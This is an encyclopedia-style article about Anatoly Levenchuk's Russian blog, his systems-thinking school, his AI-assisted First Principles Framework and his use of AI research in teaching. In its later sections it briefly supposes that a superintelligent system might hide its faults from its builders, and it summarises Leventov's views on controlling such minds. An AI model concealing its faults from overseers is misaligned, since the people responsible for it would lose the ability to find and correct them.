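# Anatoly Levenchuk's "Laboratory Journal" (ailev), a Russian-language blog on AI

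## The author, the blog and its readers

*Laboratory Journal* (Лабораторный журнал) is a Russian-language blog by Anatoly Levenchuk, a Moscow strategy consultant, systems engineer and textbook author. He has kept it since the early 2000s on LiveJournal, a blogging service that hosted much of Russia's public discussion in that decade. His user name there is ailev, and many readers know the blog by that name. The title also appears in English as "Laboratory Log".

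A newcomer to the blog needs two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Systems thinking is a way of directing attention in complex projects by treating things as wholes made of parts and as parts of larger wholes. *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking* (Levenchuk, 2023) illustrates systems thinking with a pair of scissors. For the person cutting paper, the scissors consist of a cutting unit and a handle, because those parts do something while the scissors are in use. For the engineer in the factory, they consist of two halves and a screw. Both divisions are correct, and a project needs both. Levenchuk complains that people trying to think of working parts often picture an exploded diagram of the hardware.

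### From Rostov to the early Russian internet

Most of what is recorded about Levenchuk's career comes from Levenchuk himself or his firm. The fullest account is *Levenchuk Anatoly*, a biography from 2000 on the site of TechInvestLab, the company he founded. According to this biography, he was born in Rostov-on-Don in 1958, graduated in chemistry, worked at his university's computing centre and then headed a group of programmers at the city's medical college. In 1987 he founded a computer science club in Rostov, and in those years he prepared 13 lecture courses for the city's programmers. He moved to Moscow in 1989 and became a management consultant.

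He spent the 1990s mainly on building Russia's securities market, and began publishing online during that work. The name ailev comes from an email account that he has used since 1991 and kept from an association of securities traders he had founded. The same address appears under the title of his 2023 paper. Early in 1991 he also started a moderated discussion group about markets, in which someone approved each message before it appeared. It ran on Relcom, a Soviet computer network, and was part of Usenet, a worldwide system of text discussion groups older than the web. TechInvestLab describes it as the first moderated group in the former USSR, a claim that comes from Levenchuk himself. From November 1994 he launched about 20 websites for investment companies, exchanges and regulators, and in the spring of 1998 he began a column in *Computerra*, a computer weekly.

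*Russia* (1998), a report by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), describes Levenchuk as the webmaster of a site about SORM-2, a planned surveillance regulation. He said the regulation would let the FSB, the successor to the KGB, read email and internet traffic without a warrant. Every Russian provider would have to install a surveillance device at its own expense and run a high-speed line from it to the local FSB office. He did not expect to stop the plan, but hoped people would see his site. "All I can do is put the information on my web page," he said. The reporter credited him with publicizing the plan, but the foreign campaigners in the story were answering RFE/RL's own questions, so they are poor evidence of how many people the site reached.

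The campaign ran on the Moscow Libertarium, a digital-freedom website sponsored by an institute Levenchuk had founded. According to a press article that Libertarium reposted, news of SORM-2 had leaked out there. The site accepted contributions from others as well as publishing his, and it had discussion pages in Russian and English. *Street Life*, a column in The Independent, described visitors that same year sending in banners for an online demonstration, including a mock plea from the FSB: "Write more slowly please, we can't keep up." LiveJournal did not yet exist, but Levenchuk already had most of what a blog would later offer, a page he controlled where strangers could answer him.

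Levenchuk then moved into systems engineering, the discipline of designing large technical projects as wholes, from initial requirements through maintenance. *Anatoly Levenchuk*, a biography on the website of Ontolog Forum, a community of ontology specialists, lists him as principal consultant on systems engineering reform in the Russian nuclear industry from 2008 to 2011, and on an equipment catalogue for shipbuilders in 2011. He also founded the Russian chapter of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering. An ontology here is an explicit account of the kinds of objects in a field and how they relate, often in a form that software can process. His firm published an ontology editor, and that project had its own LiveJournal community.

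Levenchuk's ontology work brought him close to AI, because for years many researchers hoped that hand-built formal descriptions of the world would give machines something to reason with. He had a professional stake in this idea. In his 2023 paper he dates the peak of such work in systems engineering to 2008 to 2013, the years of his own nuclear and shipbuilding projects. After that, he writes, people stopped regarding formal ontologies as an advance towards AI, even under the new name "knowledge graphs".

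Teaching has taken up much of his time since then. *Левенчук Анатолий*, his speaker page for the SQA Days software-testing conferences, describes a decade of "education for the educated": university courses in systems thinking, textbooks, problem sets and online classes. He is now scientific head of Aisystant, a school for engineers and managers. Its curriculum is based on what he calls the intelligence stack, an ordered list of general thinking practices. He also maintains the *First Principles Framework (FPF)* (Levenchuk, 2026), a public specification of reasoning patterns for people and AI agents. In the July 2026 version, he credits AI agents with assistance and calls the framework an "eternal alpha", already in use and still changing.

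### Why LiveJournal

The American programmer Brad Fitzpatrick started LiveJournal in April 1999 to keep his school friends up to date. It combined a blog with a social network. Users kept journals, subscribed to one another's as "friends", and argued in the comments. LiveJournal was one of several such services in the English-speaking world, but in Russia its name was almost a synonym for blogging. It later came under Russian ownership.

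In 2006, Global Voices, an international network that reports on citizen media, published a guide to English-language blogs about Russia. Its compiler had found dozens, but she still thought the "huge, cacophonous Russian-language playground" of LiveJournal dwarfed them all. She wrote that everyone in Russia seemed to have an account. This was only her impression, but she had just spent a long time looking for alternatives.

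Well-known people used the service too, and quarrelled there in public. In 2007 the novelist Dmitry Bykov told a newspaper that anyone with a LiveJournal had an obvious psychological pathology. The gallery owner Marat Guelman replied on his own LiveJournal (translated by Global Voices, 2007). He argued that people kept diaries before the internet, and that some knew their diaries would be published. He said he had always preferred diaries to fiction, and that Tolstoy's had changed him in a way that *War and Peace* had not. A few years later a LiveJournal user ranked Russia's bloggers by how often their names appeared in the word statistics of Yandex, the Russian search engine. The top three in Global Voices' *Russia* (2011) were a graphic designer, the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov and a ballet dancer.

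Levenchuk's consulting clients and an opposition politician's supporters could therefore read both men on the same service, through the same account. A specialist who opened a blog there did not have to build an audience from nothing, as he would have on a separate website. The diary form also suited Levenchuk's practice of working out his thoughts by writing them down. The title fits this practice, because *laboratornyi zhurnal* is the ordinary Russian term for the notebook in which a chemist records experiments, and nobody expects finished essays in one.

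### Dates and addresses

The biographies do not date the first post or count the posts, so the blog's age has to be estimated from indirect evidence. According to the SQA Days conference page, Levenchuk has been writing *Laboratory Journal* for "almost 20 years". The statement is undated, but the talks on the page run from June 2020 to July 2023. If he supplied it for one of those talks, the blog began somewhere between 2000 and 2005. This is consistent with his biography from 2000, which describes websites, a newsgroup and a magazine column in detail but does not mention a blog.

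The blog was still on LiveJournal two decades later. Levenchuk's Ontolog Forum biography links to a paper from 2023, so it was last updated that year or later. Its link for the blog is a LiveJournal address, though a misspelling breaks it. TechInvestLab's *About Us* page lists a second blog, in English, under his surname. The conference page links to two Telegram chats, but these are support groups for students on his courses, not a continuation of the journal.

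A club forum for people who study systems thinking is a better candidate for the blog's second site. *Новая Gemini 2.5 pro обо мне, любимом* (roughly, "The new Gemini 2.5 Pro on my own dear self") is a first-person post there, evidently by Levenchuk. It includes a description of Levenchuk that the writer got from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model released in 2025. In that description he is a key educator, mainly within the Russian-speaking professional community. The writer remarks that the "educator" part will soon get lost after all the recent repositioning and rebranding, and treats this as unimportant. So Levenchuk was apparently posting on the forum by 2025. It is unclear from one post whether the forum had replaced LiveJournal, carried copies of the same entries or was used for separate notes.

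### What the subscriber count shows

The Ontolog Forum biography gives the most specific figure for the blog's readership, "more than 3,000 subscribers". TechInvestLab's page gives only "thousands of followers" for the Russian and English blogs together. That page is dated 3 December 2020, but so is the biography from 2000 on the same site, so the date doesn't show when the text was written.

Both figures probably come from Levenchuk himself, so they do not confirm each other. TechInvestLab is his own firm. The Ontolog Forum text repeats whole phrases from the 2000 biography, including the odd expression "nondocumentary initial public offerings", so he most likely sent it in. This is no reason to think the number false, because LiveJournal displayed subscriber counts on public profile pages, where an exaggeration would have been easy to catch. The figure is, however, rounded, from an unknown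 day, and chosen by someone introducing himself to colleagues.

A following of 3,000 was respectable by the standards of Russian LiveJournal, where users called bloggers with at least a thousand friends *tysyachniki*, or "thousanders". According to Global Voices, the status could be impressive or dubious depending on the blog, since there were many ways to inflate the number. Ranking services therefore also counted the sites that linked to a blog and the comments it drew, and their results often disagreed. Levenchuk's figure of 3,000 comes without comparable figures for links or comments.

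Even an accurate subscriber count doesn't show how many people read the blog. Some subscribers stopped visiting LiveJournal years ago without unsubscribing, and such accounts accumulate over two decades. The count also misses people who arrive by a link or a search and read without an account, which on a public blog can be a large group. The number of regular readers could be well below 3,000 or above it. Accounts carry no reliable information about their owners' professions, and people follow writers they disagree with, so subscribers can't be assumed to be engineers or to share Levenchuk's views on AI.

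The school's figures indicate a smaller but more committed audience. According to Ontolog Forum, Aisystant has about 120 students on its courses daily, while Levenchuk's 2023 paper has "several hundred people a week" following the curriculum. Both can be true, since 120 students a day would total 840 a week if nobody came twice, and the usual overlap would reduce that to a few hundred. Both numbers again come from Levenchuk's side, and neither source gives the number of students who read the blog.

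Levenchuk has outside readers too, though the clearest case concerns a book rather than the blog. Psybertron's *Definition as a Coffin?*, a post on an English-language philosophy blog, discusses an idea from Levenchuk's *Systems Thinking 2020*, the basis of a course at the Systems Management School. The idea is that a fixed definition can become a coffin for thought, and the blogger compares it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's plea to scientists to hold off on definitions. A subscriber count for Levenchuk's blog would not have included this reader.

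## Thinking by writing in public

Levenchuk's distrust of fixed definitions fits his practice of thinking by writing, in which the author starts before a thought is clear and works it out while writing. Most people instead use writing to record thoughts they have already had. Aisystant's *Transition to the use of thinking*, a page of the systems thinking course at Levenchuk's school, states the idea most bluntly: "if you don't write - you don't think". The page is unsigned, but Levenchuk has written textbooks on the same subject, so the wording is probably his or close to it.

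Aisystant's *Conceptual Minimum of a Modern Person*, from the same course, explains the reasoning behind the slogan. It argues that one person's memory can't hold a complicated project, and that even pen and paper make it easier to manage attention, add to what the brain can remember and let other people see the result. Anyone deep in thought without notes or a computer model is therefore "definitely doing something wrong". The page also cites research on whether human thinking extends beyond the brain into the body and its tools. If it does, a notebook is part of the thinking as well as a place to store it.

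Taken literally, the slogan is false. People often reason silently, and someone can have an idea for months before finding words or a formula for it. Some clear thinkers never learn to write well. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that when a problem has more parts than a person can keep in mind, they will probably lose track of some unless they write their reasoning down. Aisystant argues for its stronger version by analogy with cycling, playing the piano and learning a language, not from measurements of its students.

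Levenchuk defines the practice under his own name in the December 2025 description of his First Principles Framework (FPF). He calls it "thinking by modelling", and explains it as putting thought into structured artefacts instead of keeping everything in one's head. In the school's course, modelling mostly means filling in tables. Aisystant prefers tables and plain text to diagrams of boxes and arrows, because a table makes the writer say what kind of thing each object is. In an invented shipyard table, for example, a column headed "engine" has a cell that reads "port diesel, hull 14". The cell names one object, and the heading gives its type in the shipbuilders' own language. The writer also keeps a more general type in mind, such as "system", and this step, which colleagues may never see, is the systems thinking. A student who can fill in a table in five minutes has the skill, while one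 who needs three days doesn't have it yet.

### What kind of writing it is

Systems World Club's *How to start thinking through writing*, a beginners' guide on the school's forum, contrasts thinking by writing with journalism and blogging. A journalist reporting an event, or someone writing a friend directions to their house, already knows the content and only has to convey it, which the guide doesn't count as thinking. A person who thinks by writing is trying to form an opinion they don't yet have, and is their own main reader. The guide tells beginners to "let the whole world wait" and ignore the usual editor's advice that a text must be useful to its audience.

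That also separates the practice from the finished essay, whose author has usually removed the false starts. It is closer to keeping a diary, since a diarist also writes for himself, but these posts follow a problem rather than the writer's days, and the guide insists on publishing them. The writer is supposed to disregard the public while writing and face its reaction after publishing. Borrowing the writer Nassim Taleb's phrase "skin in the game", the guide argues that people who write only for themselves have less reason to improve.

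The blog's title refers to a laboratory notebook, which chemists keep by certain rules. They date the entries, keep them in order, and leave failed runs next to successful ones. Careful chemists strike out an error instead of tearing out the page. The polished account comes later, in a paper. Levenchuk, a chemist by training, would know these rules. A reader who takes the title seriously should treat each post as his view on that date, expect later posts to contradict it, and look for the newest one before quoting him. But LiveJournal didn't enforce these rules. An author could rewrite or delete an old entry without leaving a public trace, so it was up to Levenchuk to keep the blog as a laboratory notebook.

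### From a note to a textbook

The school's instructions for writing a post start with reading, during which the student writes down passages and passing thoughts. Systems World Club insists that nobody should begin a post from a blank page. By this account, people who complain that they have nothing to write have confused cause and effect, since the ideas come from the writing. The student then spends 30 minutes going through the notes for a topic, 20 on a structure, 60 on the text, and 30 on editing and publishing. The student publishes the post however short or simple it is. The first one is due in the first week of study.

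The guide also mentions students who put off posting because they haven't read "Ayrens' book". This is presumably Sönke Ahrens's *How to Take Smart Notes*, which popularized the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's card index. Luhmann linked each new card to older ones, so that arguments developed from the collection over the years. The guide doesn't describe this linking, but its rule that posts must come from earlier notes depends on something similar.

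Publishing involves other people in the writing. In the school's introductory course, Aisystant sets seven homework assignments, each based on the student's own life and work and each ending as a draft posted in the school's club. Students who take the course with an instructor also get their homework reviewed. Students spend most of their time writing. According to Aisystant's *Features of presenting educational material*, an hour of writing posts and filling in tables may need only ten minutes with the textbook, which serves as a help file. The school estimates that someone who reads the book carefully but skips the tasks has done a sixth of the course. Aisystant's *intellect stack and self development stack* lists thinking through writing as a lifetime practice, alongside time management and slow reading.

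These are rules for beginners, and Levenchuk may work differently himself. Dated texts give partial evidence for the last step, the reuse of a thought in a textbook. One example is the idea that a description is not the thing it describes. In the systems thinking course, which presents the subject "as of 2024", Aisystant warns students that a table cell contains a description of a project object, not the object itself. By September 2025 Levenchuk had made this a numbered rule of FPF, "Strict Distinction", with the corollary that only systems, not documents, carry out work. In July 2026 he applied it to a common habit among engineers, writing that architecture is the structure of a thing, not the diagram or the document that approves it. Over about two years the idea became more general and then more practical. None of the three texts is a blog post, so they show how the idea moved from course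 to specification but not from journal to course.

### The First Principles Framework

FPF, the largest product of this way of working, follows the style of a technical standard and looks very little like a blog. Its *Preface (non-normative)* describes a reasoning pattern as a contract, in contrast to a tutorial or a "best practice" blog post. Each pattern sets out a problem, the pressures that make it hard and a solution, and ends with a checklist. Some patterns set rules for vocabulary. A word such as "service" has a meaning only within a stated context, and moving it to another context requires an explicit translation that states what is lost.

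Other patterns deal with trust. FPF scores a claim on how formally someone has stated it, where it applies and how well evidence supports it. When a conclusion rests on several pieces of evidence, its reliability is that of the weakest:

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rule gives 0.3, while the average would be 0.67. The rule is pessimistic by design, and it stops a team from hiding one bad score among several good ones.

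Levenchuk gives the example of a team deciding whether to buy, fine-tune or build a set of AI agents for its product. He warns that when the team meets, the option with the loudest support can win before anyone knows what they are comparing. With FPF, the team first separates the product from the agents and from the people who will change it. It then lists the alternatives, defines "better", and identifies which test result would justify a commitment.

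Levenchuk keeps the framework on GitHub, a code-sharing site. GitHub saves successive revisions, so the repository is a stricter laboratory notebook than LiveJournal. The readme, the repository's introductory file, shows how he has credited AI. A large language model (LLM) produces text in reply to a request. An AI agent uses an LLM to carry out a task over many steps, often editing files itself.

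| Version | Credit | Description of FPF |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Levenchuk as primary author, with LLM assistance | An operating system for thought |
| January 2026 | Levenchuk as primary author, with LLM assistance | The same, to be added to an AI assistant as a file |
| March 2026, first text | Levenchuk as author, with LLM assistance | An operating system for thought |
| March 2026, second text | Levenchuk as author, with AI-agents assistance | The same, for engineering, research and mixed human and AI teams |
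| June 2026 | Levenchuk as author, with AI-agent assistance | A working specification for AI agents and tools |

The credit changed in March 2026, and the April and July versions keep the new wording. By June, Levenchuk had also changed the intended reader, directing the full specification at machines and offering people the readme as an introduction. The credits don't show how much of the text AI wrote, but the file sizes are some evidence. Levenchuk put the specification at about 4 megabytes in January 2026. ForgePlan's *FPF*, an explainer on the blog of a company that builds a tool using FPF's ideas, put the May version at 7 megabytes. Three megabytes in four months is very roughly 4,000 English words a day, before counting anything he replaced. Some of that will be repeated template wording, but it is still hard to see how one person could have worked out each sentence by writing it,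 and AI probably drafted much of the new text.

### Whether AI-assisted writing still counts

Whether a person can let a model do the writing depends on which part of the practice is useful. According to the beginners' guide, meaning comes from forming sentences. If so, a person who lets a model form them loses the benefit. But the Aisystant course text is more permissive. It lists AI among the tools of thinking, together with notes and intelligent people to talk to, and observes that people no longer think "with just their brains". If the valuable steps are choosing the objects, assigning their types and catching the contradictions, a person can do all of that with a draft that a machine wrote. They still have to do it, though, and it is easier to skimp on checking a fluent draft than on writing one.

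Levenchuk's published remarks concern people who use FPF with AI, and don't settle how he regards his own co-written text. He writes that a model loaded with FPF "will not think instead of you", and that without good questions it will produce confident, well-structured nonsense. The human remains the principal, and the model is an agent working within the human's framing of the problem. By July 2026 Levenchuk was arguing that stronger AI does not remove the need for this human role. A model can generate fluent options quickly, but a project still has to decide what counts as evidence, what is only a guess and which work it has authorized. Applied to FPF itself, this would make Levenchuk the thinker as long as he asks the questions and judges the answers. That is a reasonable position, but it describes how an editor thinks more than how a writer starting from scratch does.

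### Copies and tools

Other people have copied FPF, and a few have built on it. The GitHub user docxology split the September 2025 specification, then a single 37,534-line document, into separate files by part. Another person pasted Levenchuk's January 2026 readme into a personal notes site. Copying a repository takes one click, and many people do it to look at something later, so the copies prove only that their owners came across FPF. One copy of Levenchuk's July version had no stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like.

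Tools are better evidence, because making them requires understanding part of the framework. *FPF Reference* is a third-party wiki that tracks the repository and has a companion server that lets software consult the text. NeoLabHQ's *fpf*, a plugin for AI coding tools, has six commands. A programmer types a question, such as which caching strategy to use, and the AI proposes three to five competing answers, to which the programmer can add more. The AI then tests each answer for logical consistency, gathers evidence, and scores the remaining answers by their weakest link. The programmer chooses one, and the plugin saves the reasons in a file with conditions for when they expire. NeoLabHQ considers it a violation of the protocol for the AI to make an architectural choice by itself.

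NeoLabHQ built the plugin on an earlier program, quint-code, so at least two developers have turned Levenchuk's text into software. The plugin's page gives no number of users. Loading the specification takes about 600,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure and bill text, and NeoLabHQ warns that this can use up a customer's allowance quickly.

### What the style costs readers

FPF's length is even harder for people to handle than for machines. ForgePlan counted about 3,195 section headings in the May 2026 version. Levenchuk doesn't expect anyone to read it from end to end, and compares it to the source code of an operating system. In January he advised giving the file to an AI assistant and telling it to answer "with no FPF-specific terminology". This is odd advice from someone who has put so much work into exact terms, and it means many readers will know FPF only through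 a model's paraphrase.

The vocabulary explains why he gives it. One entry in the May version is called "U.RelationalPrecisionRestorationSuite". ForgePlan concludes that the specification is "written for itself" and that newcomers need translators. ForgePlan has an interest in being one of those translators, but it also likes the framework, and the headings support its conclusion. The terms also change. Pattern A.6.3.RT was called "RepresentationTransduction" in May, but in July Levenchuk was calling it "RepresentationSchemeTransition".

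Levenchuk concedes that FPF is too heavy for small tasks with quick feedback and a settled vocabulary. ForgePlan adds another exception for people who work alone and hold all the context in their heads. By the course's standards, though, these people overestimate their memory.

There is a good case for publishing work in this state. The beginners' guide says that an early post does no harm and that quality comes from the number of attempts. Readers also benefit, since they get an idea while it is still useful and can object before it is settled. On a blog, a muddled post wastes only ten minutes of a subscriber's time, and the title has already warned them. The argument is weaker for FPF, which Levenchuk calls both a "normative kernel" and an "eternal alpha", because people build on a standard when they expect it to remain stable. He has since rewritten the September 2025 text, so anyone who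 copied it has an outdated version that won't include his later revisions either.

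## AI and AGI in the blog, and how ideas reached Russian readers

Levenchuk's views on AI are easiest to date from his conference talks, his 2023 paper and his school's course pages, which span 2020 to 2024. They show which English-language ideas he had taken up by then and how he used them. None of them is an entry in *Laboratory Journal*, where he may have written about other ideas, or about the same ones years earlier.

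According to SQA Days, Levenchuk has run AI projects as well as engineering ones. In his teaching, he mostly takes concepts that researchers developed for machines and uses them to educate people. He rarely treats AI as a technology to forecast or fear.

### Intelligence as a skill

AI researchers separate narrow systems, which do one kind of job, from general or "strong" ones. Aisystant's *System thinking as a strong/universal/common*, a page from the school's course, applies the same division to people. It describes growing sunflowers and calculating lenses as applied skills, and intelligence as the skill a person needs when no method they know fits the situation.

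The school refines this by distinguishing tasks from problems. A task is work with a known method and known resources, so a manager can hand it to one person. A problem is a situation where nobody yet knows what to do, or even which field of knowledge it belongs to. Intelligence turns problems into tasks by first finding a strategy and then planning the work. By this definition, treating some diseases is now a task, but treating others is still a problem, as is achieving immortality.

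The AI researcher François Chollet proposed something similar in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a chess program that can't learn anything else scores badly however well it plays. Aisystant doesn't cite him on this page, and the similarity doesn't prove that the idea came from him. Chollet wanted a way to measure machines, whereas Levenchuk wanted a curriculum.

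That curriculum, the intelligence stack, is Levenchuk's main adaptation of ideas about AI. He was presenting it at conferences by 2020. The 2023 version has 16 practices. From the bottom up, they are conceptualization, composure, semantics, mathematics, physics, theory of concepts, ontology, algorithmics, logic, rationality, research, aesthetics, ethics, rhetoric, methodology and systems engineering. Each is easier to explain with the help of those below it, so students start at the bottom. Aisystant calls this "curriculum learning", a machine-learning term for training a neural network on easy examples before hard ones.

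The order of the practices is not strict. Many people argue persuasively without having studied logic, and children have firm views on fairness long before they learn about algorithms. Aisystant allows for this by saying that the upper practices "usually" depend on the lower ones, that the set may change and that other versions may exist. In his 2020 talks, Levenchuk listed systems thinking as a separate practice in the stack, but by 2023 it was no longer on the list, and the course now builds it from several other practices.

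Analyst Days' abstract of the 2023 talk, *Intellect stack for engineers and managers*, starts from the claim that all people are born about equally intelligent, at least compared with cats. Levenchuk argues that learning then makes a dramatic difference, and his example is the gap between "a jungle native" and a systems engineer at a very successful start-up. This is a poor example by his own definition, because someone who lives in a forest constantly solves problems that no textbook describes, and the engineer would do badly there.

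### A problem worked through the stack

The practices are meant for problems that a manager has no procedure for. Suppose a city bus company installs new scheduling software, and within three months a fifth of its drivers resign, although pay has not changed and every route has a driver on paper.

She begins with conceptualization, which means finding and naming the objects involved. "Low morale" is hard to act on, so she lists things people can point to, such as trips, breaks and shifts. Composure means writing her reasoning down and keeping her attention on it through weeks of other work. With semantics she separates words from the things they refer to, and finds that "shift" covers only paid hours in the software, while the drivers use it for everything from leaving home to getting back. The new schedules have kept the paid hours the same but split many shifts in two, with an unpaid four-hour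 gap in the middle of the day.

She uses the theory of concepts to state how the objects relate: a shift consists of trips and belongs to one driver. Ontology adds levels, with trips inside shifts and shifts inside a weekly roster. The software optimizes one day at a time, but the harm appears a level higher, in the driver's week. This is still a guess, so she tests it, as research and rationality require, by comparing resignations among drivers with many split shifts and drivers with few. Ethics is relevant because passengers want buses at rush hour and drivers want their afternoons free. Under methodology, she looks at who draws up the rosters and how. Under systems engineering, she can now assign tasks: limit split shifts to two a week at one depot, run that roster for eight weeks, and count resignations.

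A good manager might have reached the same conclusion sooner by asking a driver. The school accepts that general thinking can't replace knowledge of a trade. Aisystant's *Does system thinking replace applied thinking?* warns that people who never become professionals at anything will stay "smart in general" and "always promising".

Training in general thinking may not carry over to unfamiliar problems at all. Psychologists call this far transfer, and experiments since the early 1900s have mostly found little of it. People who practise one kind of reasoning get better at that kind. Aisystant argues that a trained person without talent will easily outperform a gifted one without training, and gives the example of Mowgli, who was raised by wolves and would not even be able to speak. This shows that people need some education, but not that lessons in ontology help with practical work such as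 running a bus depot. The school's homework is a better defence, because students who practise on their own projects don't have to transfer what they learn as far.

### The research in the 2023 paper

In his paper, Levenchuk distinguishes three generations of systems thinking by the period they cover. In the 1940s, people studied a system while it was operating. Later, engineers also considered its construction, including the people and tools involved. The current generation adds evolution, because engineers now keep changing a design for as long as anyone uses the product. On evolution, he relies on English-language research in physics, biology and AI, much of it from 2021 and 2022.

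The paper summarizes and synthesizes that research. Levenchuk seems to have written it directly in English. His draft, *Towards the ontology of third generation systems approach*, which he posted to an English-language forum, has "штуке", a form of the Russian word for "thing", in the middle of an English sentence where it makes no sense. Typing "inert" with the keyboard set to Russian produces those letters, and the published version has "inert".

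Levenchuk leans most on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed and which Chris Fields, Michael Levin and others have extended. According to this principle, anything that keeps its form over time acts as if it were avoiding surprise. Surprise has an exact meaning here. If a system's internal model gave an observation o the probability p(o), the surprise is −ln p(o). An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Free energy adds a second term:

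F = −ln p(o) + D

D measures how far the system's current guess about the causes of o is from the best guess its model allows. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise, and a system that keeps F low also keeps surprise low. It can keep F low by improving its model or by acting to make the world fit the model.

Levenchuk uses this as a "scaleless" theory that applies equally to particles, people and societies. He describes a molecule as a proto-agent that measures its surroundings. He counts a 2022 experiment among the theory's strongest confirmations. In it, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected living neurons to the video game Pong. The neurons received unpredictable stimulation when they missed the ball and regular stimulation when they hit it, and they got better at the game. This result fits the principle, but it also fits the simpler explanation that irregular stimulation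 works as a punishment. And a principle that holds for all stable objects can't by itself explain what makes some of them intelligent.

In the paper, Levenchuk also uses AI research to support a comparison between engineering and evolution. In his example, a crab with a bad claw has to die before evolution can try another claw, and evolution then replaces the whole animal. Engineers keep the design in a file, which he calls the "memome" by analogy with the genome. They can test claws in a simulation and replace only the claw. He cites *Evolution through Large Models*, a 2022 paper by Joel Lehman and colleagues in which a language model proposes changes to programs in place of random mutations.

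In another case he keeps the term "open-endedness" but drops the claim about AI. In *Open-endedness* (2017), Stanley, Lehman and Soros presented open-endedness as a grand challenge for computer science and suggested that it could be both a way of discovering intelligence and a component of AI. Levenchuk mentions it in one sentence, as biologists' name for development without end, while discussing products that engineers keep adapting to their surroundings. But open-endedness in the original sense means producing new kinds of things indefinitely, and engineers can continuously upgrade an airliner for forty years without producing a new kind of thing.

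Levenchuk disputes almost none of the research he cites because he follows a rule that he bases on the philosopher Karl Popper. If he knows of no criticism of a theory and can't immediately think of a refutation, he treats it as the best available and teaches it. His phrase for this is "replicate memes of those theories". The rule lets ideas reach students quickly, but a theory can pass it because the teacher hasn't come across its critics. The free energy principle had plenty of critics by 2023, and he mentions none of them.

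### From physics to advice for managers

The concept of frustration, which comes from the physics of magnets, shows how much an idea can change on its way to students. Suppose three atoms sit at the corners of a triangle, and each pair has its lowest energy when the two point in opposite directions. Two atoms can do that, but the third must then match one of them, so the three pairs can't all be at their lowest energy. In 2022 the physicist Vitaly Vanchurin and colleagues proposed that evolution is a form of learning, driven by similar conflicts between levels such as the cell and the organism. Levenchuk concluded that systems inevitably gain levels as they evolve. Tapeworms are a possible counterexample, since they lost the gut their ancestors had, though he could answer that he means the living world as a whole, not every branch.

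A page for beginners in Aisystant's *Systems Approach 3.0* calls frustrations "misalignments". Its examples are countries that go to war, or fall apart because the communities inside them disagree. It advises project teams to consider more than one level, cooperate with teams on other levels where necessary, and try to identify every misalignment. The page leaves out the thermodynamics and the researchers' names. It also describes the second generation of the systems approach as taking many stakeholders into account, while the paper puts more weight on the systems that do the building. Students get advice they can use immediately, but they can't tell from the page that it rests partly on a speculative theory from 2022.

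### AI as one more system

Levenchuk also looks for levels in AI products. *Практики меметики. Роль “мемаджер” в 2022-2023 г* (2023), a rough transcript of a talk about memes at the school's April conference, includes an exchange about whether ChatGPT changes during a conversation. Levenchuk answers that it does, because it has memory. He adds that nobody deals with the bare model, so people should specify which "GPT" they mean. This correction is useful because a conversation doesn't alter the trained network, but the product around it stores what the user has typed and feeds it back in.

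Levenchuk takes no position on the risks of advanced AI in the published paper or in the course pages on the stack. According to Aisystant, only educated people are intellectual agents at present, and AI systems "are getting closer to them". Elsewhere, the course describes superintelligence as a hybrid of human and computer intelligences and lists it among the things projects create, after airliners, purebred sheep and a firm that makes diapers. People who worry about AI would object to this grouping, because engineers can learn from a crashed airliner and fix the next one, but a system more capable than its builders might hide its faults from them, and they might not get a second attempt.

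Roman Leventov, who writes on AI safety in English, applied much of the same research to that worry. In *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, Leventov (2023) argued that any superintelligence in the near future will be a physical system with limited energy, memory and communication speed. Existing theories of control, evolution and distributed computing will therefore apply to it, he wrote, and researchers should use many of them together before inventing new ones. Following the physicist David Deutsch, who calls humans "universal explainers", he also doubts that any category of mind exists above general intelligence, though he admits that this is far from certain. Even if he is right, a mind of the human kind that ran a thousand times faster and could copy itself would be hard to control.

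Leventov is more cautious than Levenchuk about free energy. He accepts that living systems must minimize surprise, but doesn't think this is an informative ethical principle yet. A neuron belongs to a person and the person to a family, so it is unclear whose surprise should count. It is also unclear whether an agent should choose a large reduction over one year or a small one over ten. An AI could follow the principle perfectly and still be dangerous.

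### Did the ideas spread through Levenchuk?

The claim that the blog spread English-language AI ideas among Russian readers has three parts: that the blog presented the ideas, that readers first encountered them there or found them there in a more usable form, and that readers then used them or passed them on.

Levenchuk's work as a whole certainly brought such ideas to Russian readers within a year or two of their publication, but the evidence that his blog did so is indirect. Leventov cites three works by Levenchuk from 2021 and 2022, on epistemology, rationality and systems ontology, so Levenchuk was publishing on these subjects before his 2023 paper. It is uncertain whether any of the three is a blog post.

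Russian readers may have needed a guide. Aisystant complains that a Google search for a systems thinking textbook returns, among the first results, a Russian translation of a book from 1997. Translation from Russian into English was also an obstacle. Psybertron, the English-language blogger who recommended Levenchuk's 2020 textbook, found his Russian posts too hard to follow through Google Translate, and understood him best when Levenchuk was translating his own thoughts aloud. Levenchuk's school is also inconsistent in translating its own terms. The 2023 talk calls one practice "composure", the course calls it "coherence", and the paper mentions a course in "self-collectedness", apparently all for the Russian word *sobrannost'*.

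But Russians interested in AI had other sources. Many programmers, the readers most likely to care about the subject, read English. *Building AI Safely* (Vardanian, 2025) presents an interview about AI safety that Vardanian gave in 2018 at a St Petersburg meetup for readers of LessWrong, the English-language forum where Leventov also writes. The interviewer represented the Russian Effective Altruism society, and the recording was posted on VKontakte, a Russian social network. So Russians were discussing AI safety in their own language, on a campus and online, without Levenchuk's help. Vardanian used automatic translation to make the English version, which suggests that the obstacle Psybertron met had become much smaller by 2025.

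Habr, a Russian website where programmers write for one another, has an *Artificial Intelligence* section. A typical entry announces a new version of a software assistant and explains which old package to remove first. Habr is more useful to readers who want to get something running, while Levenchuk offers a general scheme for thinking about AI. Telegram channels also compete for the same readers, and much of Russia's online discussion has moved there from LiveJournal. Some subscribers may still have first heard of Friston or Deutsch from Levenchuk, but establishing this would require their testimony.

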